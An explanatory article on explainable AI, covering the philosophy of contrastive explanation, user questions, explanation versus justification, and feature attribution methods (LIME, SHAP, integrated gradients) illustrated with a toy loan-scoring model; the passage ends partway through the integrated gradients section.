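# Explaining individual AI decisions: methods, reliability, and the difference from fairness audits

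## What is explainable AI for?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research and tools meant to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The output may be a bank's refusal of a loan, a diagnosis that software suggests to a doctor, or an odd action by a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Somebody may want to know why the system produced it, and with most modern systems even the engineers cannot tell by looking inside. The field took its present shape around a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Department of Defense. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, defines an explainable system as one that can give a human user its rationale, its strengths and weaknesses, and some idea of how it will behave in future.

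### From features to a decision

A trained model is a mathematical function that takes in pieces of information about a case, called features, and returns an output. *What do algorithms explain?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a spam filter, a function that labels each email "spam" or "no spam". Engineers collect training data, here emails that already have the right labels, and a learning procedure, rather than a programmer, searches for a function that reproduces those labels with few errors. The features can be the whole email or just a few facts about it, such as the sender's domain and the number of words.

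Many models return a numerical score instead of a label, and somebody then picks a threshold that turns the score into a decision. For example, a lender might train a model on past loans so that the score tracks the chance of repayment, and approve everyone at or above some threshold. If the lender moves the threshold, the same applicant with the same score can get a different decision, even though the model hasn't changed.

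A toy loan model, small enough to work through by hand, has three yes/no features, each counting 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- A: the applicant has a steady income
- B: the applicant has no missed payment
- C: the applicant has lived at the present address for over two years

Score = 20 + 30A + 20B + 20AC

The lender approves applicants who score 60 or more. The term AC is A multiplied by C, so it equals 1 only when A and C are both 1. Applicants therefore get the 20 points for a long stay at one address only if they also have a steady income. With three yes/no features, there are eight possible kinds of applicant.

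| A | B | C | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | refused |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | refused |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 | refused |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 40 | refused |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | refused |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 70 | approved |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 70 | approved |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 | approved |

Two people apply, and both are refused. The first has no steady income, no missed payment and a recent move (A=0, B=1, C=0), and scores 40. The second has a steady income, a missed payment and a recent move (A=1, B=0, C=0), and scores 50.

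A deep neural network does a similar job, but it passes the input through many layers of arithmetic, and the learning procedure sets the numbers (the parameters) used in each layer. *Explainable AI*, an overview from the engineering body IEEE, says such models are hard to explain because they distribute their decision logic over millions or billions of parameters, with no readable match between a parameter and a concept. A large network has no single number like the 30 in the toy model, which is the reward for a steady income. The effect of income depends instead on many parameters at once and on the rest of the input, so an engineer could print out every parameter and still be unable to explain a particular refusal.

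### Readable models and explanations after the fact

The toy model is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow its steps. Short decision trees, lists of if-then rules and points systems are also interpretable. Models that weren't built to be readable need a post-hoc explanation instead. A second procedure examines the finished model and computes an account of what it did. This account is usually an approximation, and it can sound sensible even when it is wrong about the model.

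Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all its inputs. The formula above is a complete global explanation, and "time at one address counts only for people with a steady income" is a partial one. A local explanation gives the reason for the model's output on a particular input, and either refused applicant would ask for this kind. Knowing the whole formula does not by itself determine what to tell them.

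Researchers disagree about how often people need post-hoc explanations. Gunning and Aha saw an inherent tension, with the most accurate methods tending to be the least explainable, and illustrated it with a graph they call notional. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) takes the opposite view, which has some support from lending. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) reports work on a dataset from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, and concludes that credit scoring may not need black boxes if those data are at all representative. The argument is much harder to make for images and language, because deep networks outperform other methods there. A lender may also use an opaque model whether or not it needs one, which leaves the applicant with a post-hoc explanation or none.

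### From expert systems to language models

Early AI programs had less of a problem. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, let its users type WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues based on a 1977 article, includes a session in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, lists three facts it has already established about the bacterium, and prints the rule it is trying to use. The rule says that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. The doctor can type WHY again to move up a level and ask why the program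 needs the category, or HOW to move down a level and ask where a fact came from. For one of the three facts, the reply is "You said so", with the number of the question the doctor had answered.

Experts supplied the rules, and the programmers composed them from a library of 60 basic units. Each unit had an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a sentence. The program also kept a tree of every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried, and recorded which rules failed and why. To explain a step, it looked the step up in this tree and translated it into English, so the user saw the same rule that the program had used.

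Even so, Gunning and Aha judge that these systems did not meet users' needs, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. MYCIN could print a rule but held no medical justification for it. The systems were also too brittle for real-world complexity. Models that learn from data performed far better and replaced them, but these models had no readable rules to print.

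DARPA launched its explainable AI programme in May 2017, with eleven teams building explainable systems and a twelfth working on the psychology of explanation. The programme was aimed at end users, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether a flagged event deserves a closer look, or an operator sending out an autonomous vehicle. DARPA insisted on experiments with people because it held that no automatic measure can show whether an explanation helps anyone. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's slide deck from the programme's last year, reports 12,700 participants.

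Users can now ask a language model in plain English why it did something and get a fluent reply. MYCIN's WHY command answered such questions by retrieving a record of the system's own steps. A language model instead generates its explanation the way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches whatever produced the original answer. Partly for this reason, researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the internal parts of a network compute. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* that this community and the older XAI community still work mostly separately.

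### Different people, different aims

*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey, reports the common complaint that researchers often design explanation methods around their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation rather than around the needs of the intended users. Those needs vary a lot. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish six roles around a system, including people whose records went into the training data and who may never receive a decision. Dhar and colleagues use four groups, which is enough for most purposes.

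The affected person, here the loan applicant, may be curious, or may want to contest the decision or do better next time. An applicant who contests the decision needs to check the facts behind it for errors, such as a missed payment that never happened, while one who wants to do better needs to know how a change would affect the outcome.

A professional who uses an AI system's output, such as a doctor or a loan officer, has to decide whether to accept it in each case. In Gunning and Aha's example, an analyst receives many false alarms and must filter them out, so an explanation is most valuable when the system is wrong.

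Developers use explanations to find and correct faults in their models. Turek describes a tool from Carnegie Mellon University for finding "poisoned" image classifiers, in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger that causes wrong answers. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors. A team at Berkeley used an explanation method to check whether the evidence behind a network's first guess resembled the evidence from training, and to correct the guess where it did not. This raised accuracy at distinguishing bird species from 82.3% to 85.0%, with smaller gains on dogs and aircraft.

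A regulator wants to know whether a lender's system meets a requirement, and one applicant's case rarely shows that. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) models a regulator who cannot take in a lender's full scoring model and must choose what to have explained. In this setup, the best choice is a targeted explanation, which focuses on the variables that best predict where the lender's preferences differ from the regulator's. This works better than summarizing the scoring model's average predictions or forcing the lender to use a simple, transparent model. The most accurate general summary of a scoring model can therefore be the wrong explanation for a regulator.

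The aims can also conflict. An applicant wants to know what would raise their score, but the lender, as Tomsett and colleagues note, may fear that an applicant who knows this will game the system by raising the score without becoming any likelier to repay. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, give an example from car insurance. Suppose an insurer's model uses a car's colour and its number of safety features because both correlate with claims. A driver who installs safety features lowers both the predicted and the real risk, but one who picks another colour gets a cheaper premium while remaining just as likely to make a claim. The toy loan model has a similar weakness in C. Someone with a steady income who learns that a long stay at one address earns points could move house and leave the old address on file.

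*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* replies to the lender that a credit score should run opposite to credit risk, so whatever raises the score should lower the risk. If it does not, the lender has designed the score badly. This rightly holds the lender responsible, but the standard is hard to meet because learning procedures pick up whatever predicts repayment, whether or not it influences repayment. Kühne and colleagues show that a model restricted to the causes of the outcome is safe from this kind of gaming, but lenders often do not know which features those are, and the restriction can discard useful information. While a score can be gamed, the lender has a motive to say little, and the lender usually writes the explanation. Bordt and Raidl (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the giver and receiver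 have opposing interests in most situations where people request explanations.

### Why trust is a poor aim

Much of the literature gives explainable AI the single purpose of creating trust, which is supposed to serve everybody. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) collect many quotations making this claim in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*. Renftle and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning step by step and find a gap in it, because an explanation may fail to convince its recipient, and people can come to trust a system without one, because of its past performance or the reputation of whoever promotes it.

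A deeper problem is that more trust is not always better. Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, so people can trust an untrustworthy system or distrust a trustworthy one. Kästner and colleagues describe a judge who puts great faith in a racist risk-assessment tool, and an elderly driver who will not follow a perfectly reliable navigation system. An explanation can also succeed by reducing trust. Suppose that a programming slip had turned the +20B in the toy loan model into −20B. An accurate explanation would show applicants losing points for never having missed a payment, and everybody who read it should trust the model less.

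Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, count distrust of an untrustworthy system among the proper goals of XAI. They call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and they propose testing this by measuring how much people trust the system, making the system better or worse, and then measuring trust again. If trust doesn't change, it came from something else, perhaps a polished interface. They also insist on specifying what the system is trusted to do. A loan officer might reasonably trust a score to predict defaults but not to treat different groups alike.

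DARPA's wording already allowed for this, since the programme wanted users to "appropriately trust" their systems. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists the idea that explanations achieve even that among the field's false assumptions, citing experiments in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. It proposes making users do some work before they accept a recommendation, such as explaining why it might be wrong.

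## What does "why was this decision made?" ask?

Whether an explanation of a decision is good depends on who is asking, what they expected instead, and what they will do with the answer. In *The Scientific Image*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) borrows an example in which four people explain the same death in a road crash differently and can all be right. A physician gives the cause as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a town planner as tall shrubbery at the turning.

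In one sense the answers cannot be combined, because they hold different things fixed. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and says the crash could have been avoided without the shrubbery, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and imagines better brakes.

### The parts of a why-question

Van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a question, and the question has three parts. The topic is the fact to be explained. The contrast class is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind. The relevance relation determines what kind of factor counts as an answer.

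"Why did Adam eat the apple?" can ask why he chose the apple over other fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers only the second question. Van Fraassen illustrates the relevance relation with a father who asks why the porch light is on. His son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The reply is cheeky if the father wants to know whether they are expecting company, but useful if the two are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit.

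Sometimes whether a question has an answer depends on the contrast. A mother asks why her eldest son has paresis, a disease that can follow untreated syphilis, when his brothers do not. The answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if the other members of his country club all had untreated syphilis too, nobody can explain why he got paresis and they did not.

For van Fraassen, context selects only among factors that really are relevant, so an applicant's star sign can never explain a score from the toy model. He also argues that information becomes an explanation only in relation to a question, so an all-knowing being could answer any question but would not have the one complete explanation. Someone who has the loan formula is in much the same position, with the information to answer questions about a score but no single complete explanation of it.

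### How people explain things to each other

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveyed over 250 social science publications on explanation and reached similar conclusions. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't state the alternative. They expect one or two causes, selected from a possibly infinite number, and biases influence the selection. Explaining is also social, because the explainer fits the answer to what the listener already seems to believe. Miller adds that people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying unless a cause underlies them. This is a problem for lending, where a model may have learned only that people like the applicant default more often.

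These findings describe the explanations people give and accept, which may not be accurate or complete. If a lender can choose which one or two causes to report, it can pick those that suit it.

A clear contrast at least narrows the choice of what to mention. In Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), an image classifier labels a picture "crow". If somebody wants to know why it didn't answer "magpie", it helps to point to the magpie's white colouring, but not to the beak, feathers and feet that both birds have.

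Miller distinguishes two forms of contrastive question. "Why P rather than Q?" compares what happened with something that did not happen in the same case, while "Why P here but Q there?" compares what happened in two different cases. The first refused applicant in the toy model could ask either.

This applicant has no steady income, no missed payment and a recent move (A=0, B=1, C=0), and scores 40. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it. Every approved row in the table has A=1. A steady income would raise this applicant's score to 70, while a longer stay at the same address would leave it at 40. A useful answer would therefore give the lack of a steady income as the reason and leave out the recent move.

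Suppose the lender approved a colleague who once missed a payment, and the applicant asks why the lender treated them differently. The colleague has a steady income and a long stay at one address (A=1, B=0, C=1), and scores 70. "You have no steady income" is only part of the answer, because with income alone the colleague would have scored 50 and been refused. The colleague was approved because a steady income and a long stay together earn 50 points. Time at one address is therefore part of the answer to this question, although it made no difference to the applicant's previous one.

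The colleague is the reference case, and a different reference case could give a different answer. It could even be the same applicant at an earlier date. If the lender approved the applicant with the same details last year, when its threshold was 40, then the decision changed because the lender raised the threshold, not because of any feature.

Questions that compare real cases also come up in medicine. Miller cites a study of AI-driven diagnosis in intensive care, where some clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar complaints and vital signs but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

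### Are all explanations contrastive?

Some philosophers hold that every explanation has a contrast, stated or not. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2017) examines the objection that someone can see a green flame and ask why it is there without wondering why it isn't red, or why there is a flame instead of something else. The standard reply is that the person must at least mean "why is there a green flame here rather than not?" But adding "rather than not" rules nothing out. Ruben, one of the critics, calls the addition "a tedious pleonasm", and it does seem to be there only to save the theory.

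Conversely, contrastive questions are also hard to reduce to plain ones. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, since it doesn't explain why he went out at all. In the toy model, a clean payment record likewise explains why the first refused applicant scored 40 rather than 20, but it doesn't by itself explain the 40.

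Gijsbers concludes that a question with no contrast asks for everything that made a difference, and that a contrastive explanation gives only part of that answer. Nobody can give the full answer for real events, because their causal history is too long. The toy model comes close, since its table answers every question that contrasts one of the eight kinds of applicant with another, but the table doesn't explain why the threshold is 60. So the claim that all explanations are contrastive seems too strong, since people can ask questions with no contrast. It is still a good guide in practice, because any answer short enough for a refusal letter leaves out most contrasts and will suit some questioners better than others.

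### The questions users ask

Liao, Gruen and Sarah Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, built a bank of typical user questions in nine categories. They began with questions existing methods could answer, then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM and gathered 170 questions that users might ask about their products, of which the nine categories covered 124. The table gives one question from each category, worded as the first refused applicant might ask it.

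| Category | Question | Answer from the toy model | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why | Why did I get this result? | 20 points to start with and 20 for no missed payment make 40, below 60 | One decision |
| Why not | Why didn't the lender approve me? | No steady income | One decision |
| What if | What if I had lived here for over two years? | Still 40, still refused | One decision |
| How to be that | What would get me approved? | A steady income, for a score of 70 | One decision |
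| How to still be this | What could change without altering the result? | A missed payment, a longer stay, or both | One decision |
| How | How does the model work overall? | The formula and the threshold | Whole system |
| Input | What data did it learn from? | Not in the formula | Whole system |
| Output | What is the score good for? | Not in the formula | Whole system |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Not in the formula | Whole system |

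The practitioners often ranked "why" and "why not" questions near the top, and repeatedly ranked questions about performance last. "Why" and "why not" questions came up for every product, typically after a surprising result. Only three of the collected questions were "what if" or "how to be" questions, perhaps because few commercial products answered them and users didn't think to ask. One practitioner complained about LIME, a method that scores each feature's contribution to a single output. LIME would attribute a garment's poor sales prospects to its boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better.

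Another practitioner, who worked on supply chains, described how the question people ask depends on what they will use the answer for. If bad weather will delay a delivery, the user can do nothing about it, but a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem.

This evidence is second-hand, since Liao and colleagues interviewed designers, all at one company, rather than users. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) sorts the questions non-experts asked in conversations about explanations. Some asked about basic machine learning concepts, others asked how the given explanation worked, and others, once they understood it, wanted a different explanation or a comparison. This fits Miller's view of explanation as a conversation. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) propose in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* that product teams first collect users' questions and then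 choose explanation techniques to match.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, starts from the organisation that has to answer. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types of explanation:

- Rationale: the reasons that led to the decision, in plain language
- Responsibility: who develops and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review
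- Data: what data went into the decision, and how
- Fairness: what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether this person received equitable treatment
- Safety and performance: what it did to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust
- Impact: how it considered the effects on the person and on society

The ICO divides each type of explanation into a process-based part, about how the organisation designed and runs the system, and an outcome-based part, about a particular decision. Rationale and data explanations bear most directly on a particular decision. The first refused applicant would learn from them that the refusal came from the lack of a steady income, and where the lender got that information. A responsibility explanation covers only process, though this includes how to request a review of one's own case. The other three types mostly concern the whole system but include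 some information about individual decisions. A fairness explanation, for example, might show whether a similar applicant of another ethnicity would have received the same decision.

### Reasons outside the model

Most explanations of a single decision keep the model fixed and vary the applicant, but one can also keep the applicant fixed and vary the model. The second refused applicant has a steady income, a missed payment and a recent move, and scores 50. This applicant would have been approved with a clean payment record, a longer stay at the current address, or a threshold of 50. The applicant would also have passed, with a score of 60, if different training data had led the learning procedure to award 40 points for a steady income instead of 30. An explanation that varies only the applicant's features leaves out the effects of the threshold and the training data.

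Setting the threshold means choosing whom to risk wronging. A lender can't know who will repay, so it must accept some mistakes. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call setting the level of that risk an ethical decision. At least in the US, the lender still can't give the threshold as the whole reason for a refusal. Under the credit rule quoted in the University of Chicago's *Auditing and Explaining ML* (2026), failure to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason.

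Follow-up questions are often about things outside the model, such as its training data or its designers' choices. In Miller's imagined dialogue, a program labels an image as a spider rather than a beetle because the animal has eight legs. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training set were labeled "spider". The user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program replies that its function is only to classify arthropods, a limit its designers chose. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that explaining why a model has the rules it has requires explaining how people developed it, as well as the model itself.

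### Explaining and justifying

Suppose the lender truthfully tells the first refused applicant that they were turned down for lacking a steady income. This doesn't show that the lender is right to give income so much weight, or to reward a long stay only when the applicant also has a steady income. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. If a programming slip made a lender penalise clean payment records, the lender could fully explain the resulting refusals but couldn't justify them.

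Explanation and justification are easy to confuse. The ICO describes the primary aim of explaining AI decisions as "justifying a particular result" to the person affected. In law, *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as one part of a justification, and notes that giving a reason usually means citing a rule or principle broader than the decision. A judge can then defend that principle. The 30 points for a steady income were set by a learning procedure, and someone still has to defend them.

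Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, says that most research in explainable AI aims to help people assess whether a decision is justified. An explanation can provide evidence for that assessment, but Selbst and Barocas point out that people usually rely on intuition to move from the explanation to a judgment. For example, they see that a model relied on income, find this sensible, and accept the result. Yet lenders and others value machine learning partly because it finds statistical relationships that defy intuition, and intuition is a poor way to judge decisions based on those relationships.

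A lender can also justify using a model without explaining any individual decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, treat justification as a matter of using the model on everyone. Part of that justification is the model's reliability, which experts usually establish from its overall track record. The developers and the organisation that uses the model bear the burden of proof. Huang and Grote note an opposing view, that justifying a decision requires giving the reasons for that particular decision. This view has some force in lending, because a model with a good record over thousands of loans can still be wrong about one applicant.

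The applicant needs evidence about their own case to get a mistake corrected. Freiesleben and colleagues describe an explanation showing that asking for a larger loan would raise the chance of approval. The applicant may rightly find this absurd, but it shows only that the model is wrong about somebody with similar features, not necessarily about this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three stronger grounds for reversal: equally well-supported models give different results for the applicant, the lender has overlooked information that would overturn the decision, or the lender has recorded a feature wrongly. A truthful explanation can help with a wrong record by showing which entry to check. If the first refused applicant does have a steady income, the correct score is 70 and the lender should have approved the loan.

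## Which inputs counted in a decision, and by how much?

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to one output of a model. For the first refused applicant, it might put the lack of a steady income at −40 points and the recent move at −10. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. They can give different numbers for the same decision even when all three work correctly, because they make different comparisons.

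The comparison matters even for a model that just adds up points. Suppose the toy loan model had no AC term, so that Score = 20 + 30A + 20B. Multiplying each weight by the applicant's value gives 20 points for the clean payment record and 0 for income. This compares the applicant with someone whose features are all 0, which for payments means someone who has missed one. But the lender could instead record "has a missed payment" as M and write the same model as 40 + 30A − 20M. The applicant's M is 0, so the payment record would then contribute nothing. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which being male gets a share of 0 or −10 depending only on whether the data code men as 0 or 1.

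The AC term adds a second problem, because it isn't obvious how many of its 20 points belong to income and how many to address.

### LIME

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain any model that one can run, without looking inside it. The hope is that a complicated model behaves almost like a simple points system if one looks only at cases close to the one in question. The method has four steps:

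1. Describe the case in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of an image, even if the model itself works with something less readable.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by removing parts at random, and run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls off.
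4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, counting errors on heavily weighted copies the most, and let it use only a few parts.

In symbols, if $f$ is the original model, $z$ runs over the copies and $\pi(z)$ is a copy's weight, LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that makes this sum small:

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - g(z)\bigr]^2$$

The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

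The toy loan model has only eight possible inputs, so a linear fit can use all of them without sampling. With equal weights, the fit is 15 + 40A + 20B + 10C. The slope for a steady income is 40, the average of the 30 points it adds for people who moved recently and the 50 it adds for everyone else. The slope for a long stay is 10 because it adds 20 points with a steady income and nothing without one. The fit is off by 5 points for every kind of applicant, and gives the first applicant 35 instead of 40.

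The next fit uses only the first applicant (A=0, B=1, C=0, score 40) and the three neighbours who each differ from that applicant in one feature. The neighbours score 70 with a steady income, 20 with a missed payment and 40 with a long stay. The fit is 20 + 30A + 20B, which matches all four cases exactly. Length of stay at the address (C) has a slope of 0 because none of these four applicants has both a steady income and a long stay.

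LIME's distance weights give a result in between. With straight-line distance, each changed feature multiplies a copy's weight by the same factor. If that factor is one third, the slopes over all eight inputs are 35, 20 and 5. A different kernel width would change the factor and could put the slope for address anywhere between 0 and 10, so whoever sets the width partly decides whether the explanation mentions the applicant's recent move.

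Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear explanation matches the model on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

### SHAP and Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. Suppose a company's profit depends on which employees come to work, and the owner wants to divide it fairly. Under the Shapley value, each employee receives the average amount their arrival adds to the profit, across every possible order of arrival. In SHAP, the features are the employees and the model's output is the profit.

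A model usually can't run with a feature missing, so the missing value has to be replaced. The simplest replacement is the value from a reference case. For example, a reference applicant with a steady income, a clean payment record and a long stay at their address (A=B=C=1) scores 90. The first applicant scores 40, so the difference to divide among the features is −50. To divide it, we switch the features one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's. Both people have clean payment records, so switching B changes nothing, and only the order of income and address matters.

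| Order of switching | Score along the way | Change at income | Change at address |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, then address | 90, 40, 40 | −50 | 0 |
| Address, then income | 90, 70, 40 | −30 | −20 |
| Average | | −40 | −10 |

The Shapley shares are therefore −40 for income, −10 for address and 0 for payments. Income accounts for the loss of its own 30 points and half of the 20-point joint bonus, and address accounts for the loss of the other half.

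If the reference instead has a steady income, a clean record and a recent move (A=1, B=1, C=0, score 70), the gap is −30. Only income differs, so its contribution is the full −30 and the contribution of address is 0.

The general formula for the share of feature $i$ among $n$ features is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ runs over every set of features that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have stand-in values. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

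The usual argument for this formula is that no other satisfies all of the following axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gap, as −40, −10 and 0 add up to −50.
- Dummy: a feature that never makes a difference gets 0.
- Symmetry: two features that always make the same difference get the same share.
- Additivity: if one adds two games together, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

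Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a slightly different list of properties. One of these, consistency, requires that a feature's share not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are.

Additivity is the least obvious of these. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) quotes game theorists who call it "mathematically convenient". It suits models that add features together, but can be uninformative for models that multiply them. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that each average zero, and their values in the case being explained are 1 and 10. The output is 10, and each feature is credited with 5, even though one value is ten times the other.

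Lundberg and Lee showed that a linear fit like LIME's returns the Shapley values SHAP uses if a particular formula replaces the distance weights. They call this method KernelSHAP. It gives mixtures that mostly resemble the reference as much weight as those that mostly resemble the applicant, and the fit has to match the model's output exactly for both the applicant and the reference. So although SHAP explains a single output, its numbers can depend on how the model behaves far from that applicant.

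An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of features, which means 8 subsets for three features and over a billion for thirty. Fast exact methods exist for some kinds of model, such as decision trees, but KernelSHAP uses a random sample of subsets. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that rerunning KernelSHAP or LIME on the same input changes the scores, and measures this noise before testing whether anything else affects the scores.

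### Filling in the missing features

SHAP usually averages over many reference cases drawn from a background dataset, such as the lender's past applicants. If all eight kinds of applicant were equally common, the average score would be 50. The first applicant's shares would then be −17.5 for income, +10 for payments and −2.5 for address. These add up to −10, the difference between the applicant's score of 40 and the average. The clean payment record now gets a positive share because half of the comparison group has missed a payment. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing the background dataset changes the quantity that SHAP estimates.

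An average can also hide large shares. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) explains a model's forecast of 210 bike rentals in a particular hour. The hour of day had an average share of only 3 rentals, even though it had the largest share in over 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the forecast relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others, and these effects mostly cancelled out. With 100 random reference cases, the 95% confidence interval for its average share ran from −36 to 15, so it was unclear whether the average was positive or negative.

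There are two main ways to draw the stand-in values. The marginal version draws them from the whole background dataset, regardless of the applicant's known features. The conditional version draws them only from people who match the applicant on those features.

Merrick and Taly use the example of a moving company to show the difference between the marginal and conditional versions. The company's hiring model recommends every man and no woman, and ignores how well anyone lifts. In the applicant data, 90% are men, and all the good lifters are men. A man who lifts well gets an output of 1, which is 0.1 above the average of 0.9. The marginal version attributes all of that 0.1 to his sex. The conditional version attributes 0.05 to his sex and 0.05 to his lifting, even though the model doesn't use lifting, because knowing that an applicant lifts well is enough to infer that he is a man and expect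 an output of 1.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in real data. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes, and it used three of ten features. The conditional version also gave shares to the other seven. This is consistent with the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the expected outputs that go into the formula, and learning that somebody lifts well changes the expected output. But each way of filling in missing features produces its own set of expected outputs, and each set has its own unique Shapley values. The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't determine which attribution to use for a given model.

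The marginal version has a different weakness because it creates cases that could not exist. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with a feature that is the product of two others. A lending model that used income, debt and the debt-to-income ratio would have the same problem, since the marginal version would combine one person's income and debt with somebody else's ratio. The training data contained no such people, so the model's outputs for them may mean little, but the marginal version still uses those outputs to calculate the shares.

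The conditional version avoids impossible cases but is hard to compute. Few people in a dataset will be exactly 5.879 feet tall, to use Chen and colleagues' example, so there may be nobody to average over. Sundararajan and Najmi work out the extreme case, where nobody else in the data shares any of a person's values. Whichever feature comes first identifies the person completely and gets credit for the whole gap, so every feature gets an equal share after averaging over all orderings, whatever the model does. In practice, researchers smooth the data or train a second model to estimate the missing values, which adds errors.

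Duplicate features also distort how much credit each input gets. Suppose an output rises by 30 only when two facts are both known, so each gets 15. If the dataset lists the second fact twice, under two names, Kumar and colleagues' formulas for the conditional version raise the first fact's share to 20 and give 5 to each copy of the second.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then proposed approximating it by assuming that the features are independent, which in effect gives the marginal version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while Merrick and Taly argue that it fails to simulate a feature's absence because it keeps the correlations between features. Chen and colleagues accept the marginal version for showing which features a model uses and the conditional version for showing what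 information its output depends on. For a refused applicant, the marginal version seems safer, since the conditional version could attribute the refusal to a feature that the lender's model never used.

### Integrated gradients

A deep network for images may have tens of thousands of inputs, so Shapley values require a lot of computation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients for such models in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when a single input changes slightly, and neural network software routinely computes it.

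The gradient at the case itself can mislead. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, which suggests that the input doesn't matter, although without it the output would have been 0. Integrated gradients therefore starts at a reference case, usually called a baseline here, moves in a straight line to the actual case, and adds up the gradients on the way. For a model $F$, a case $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the share of input $i$ is

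$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

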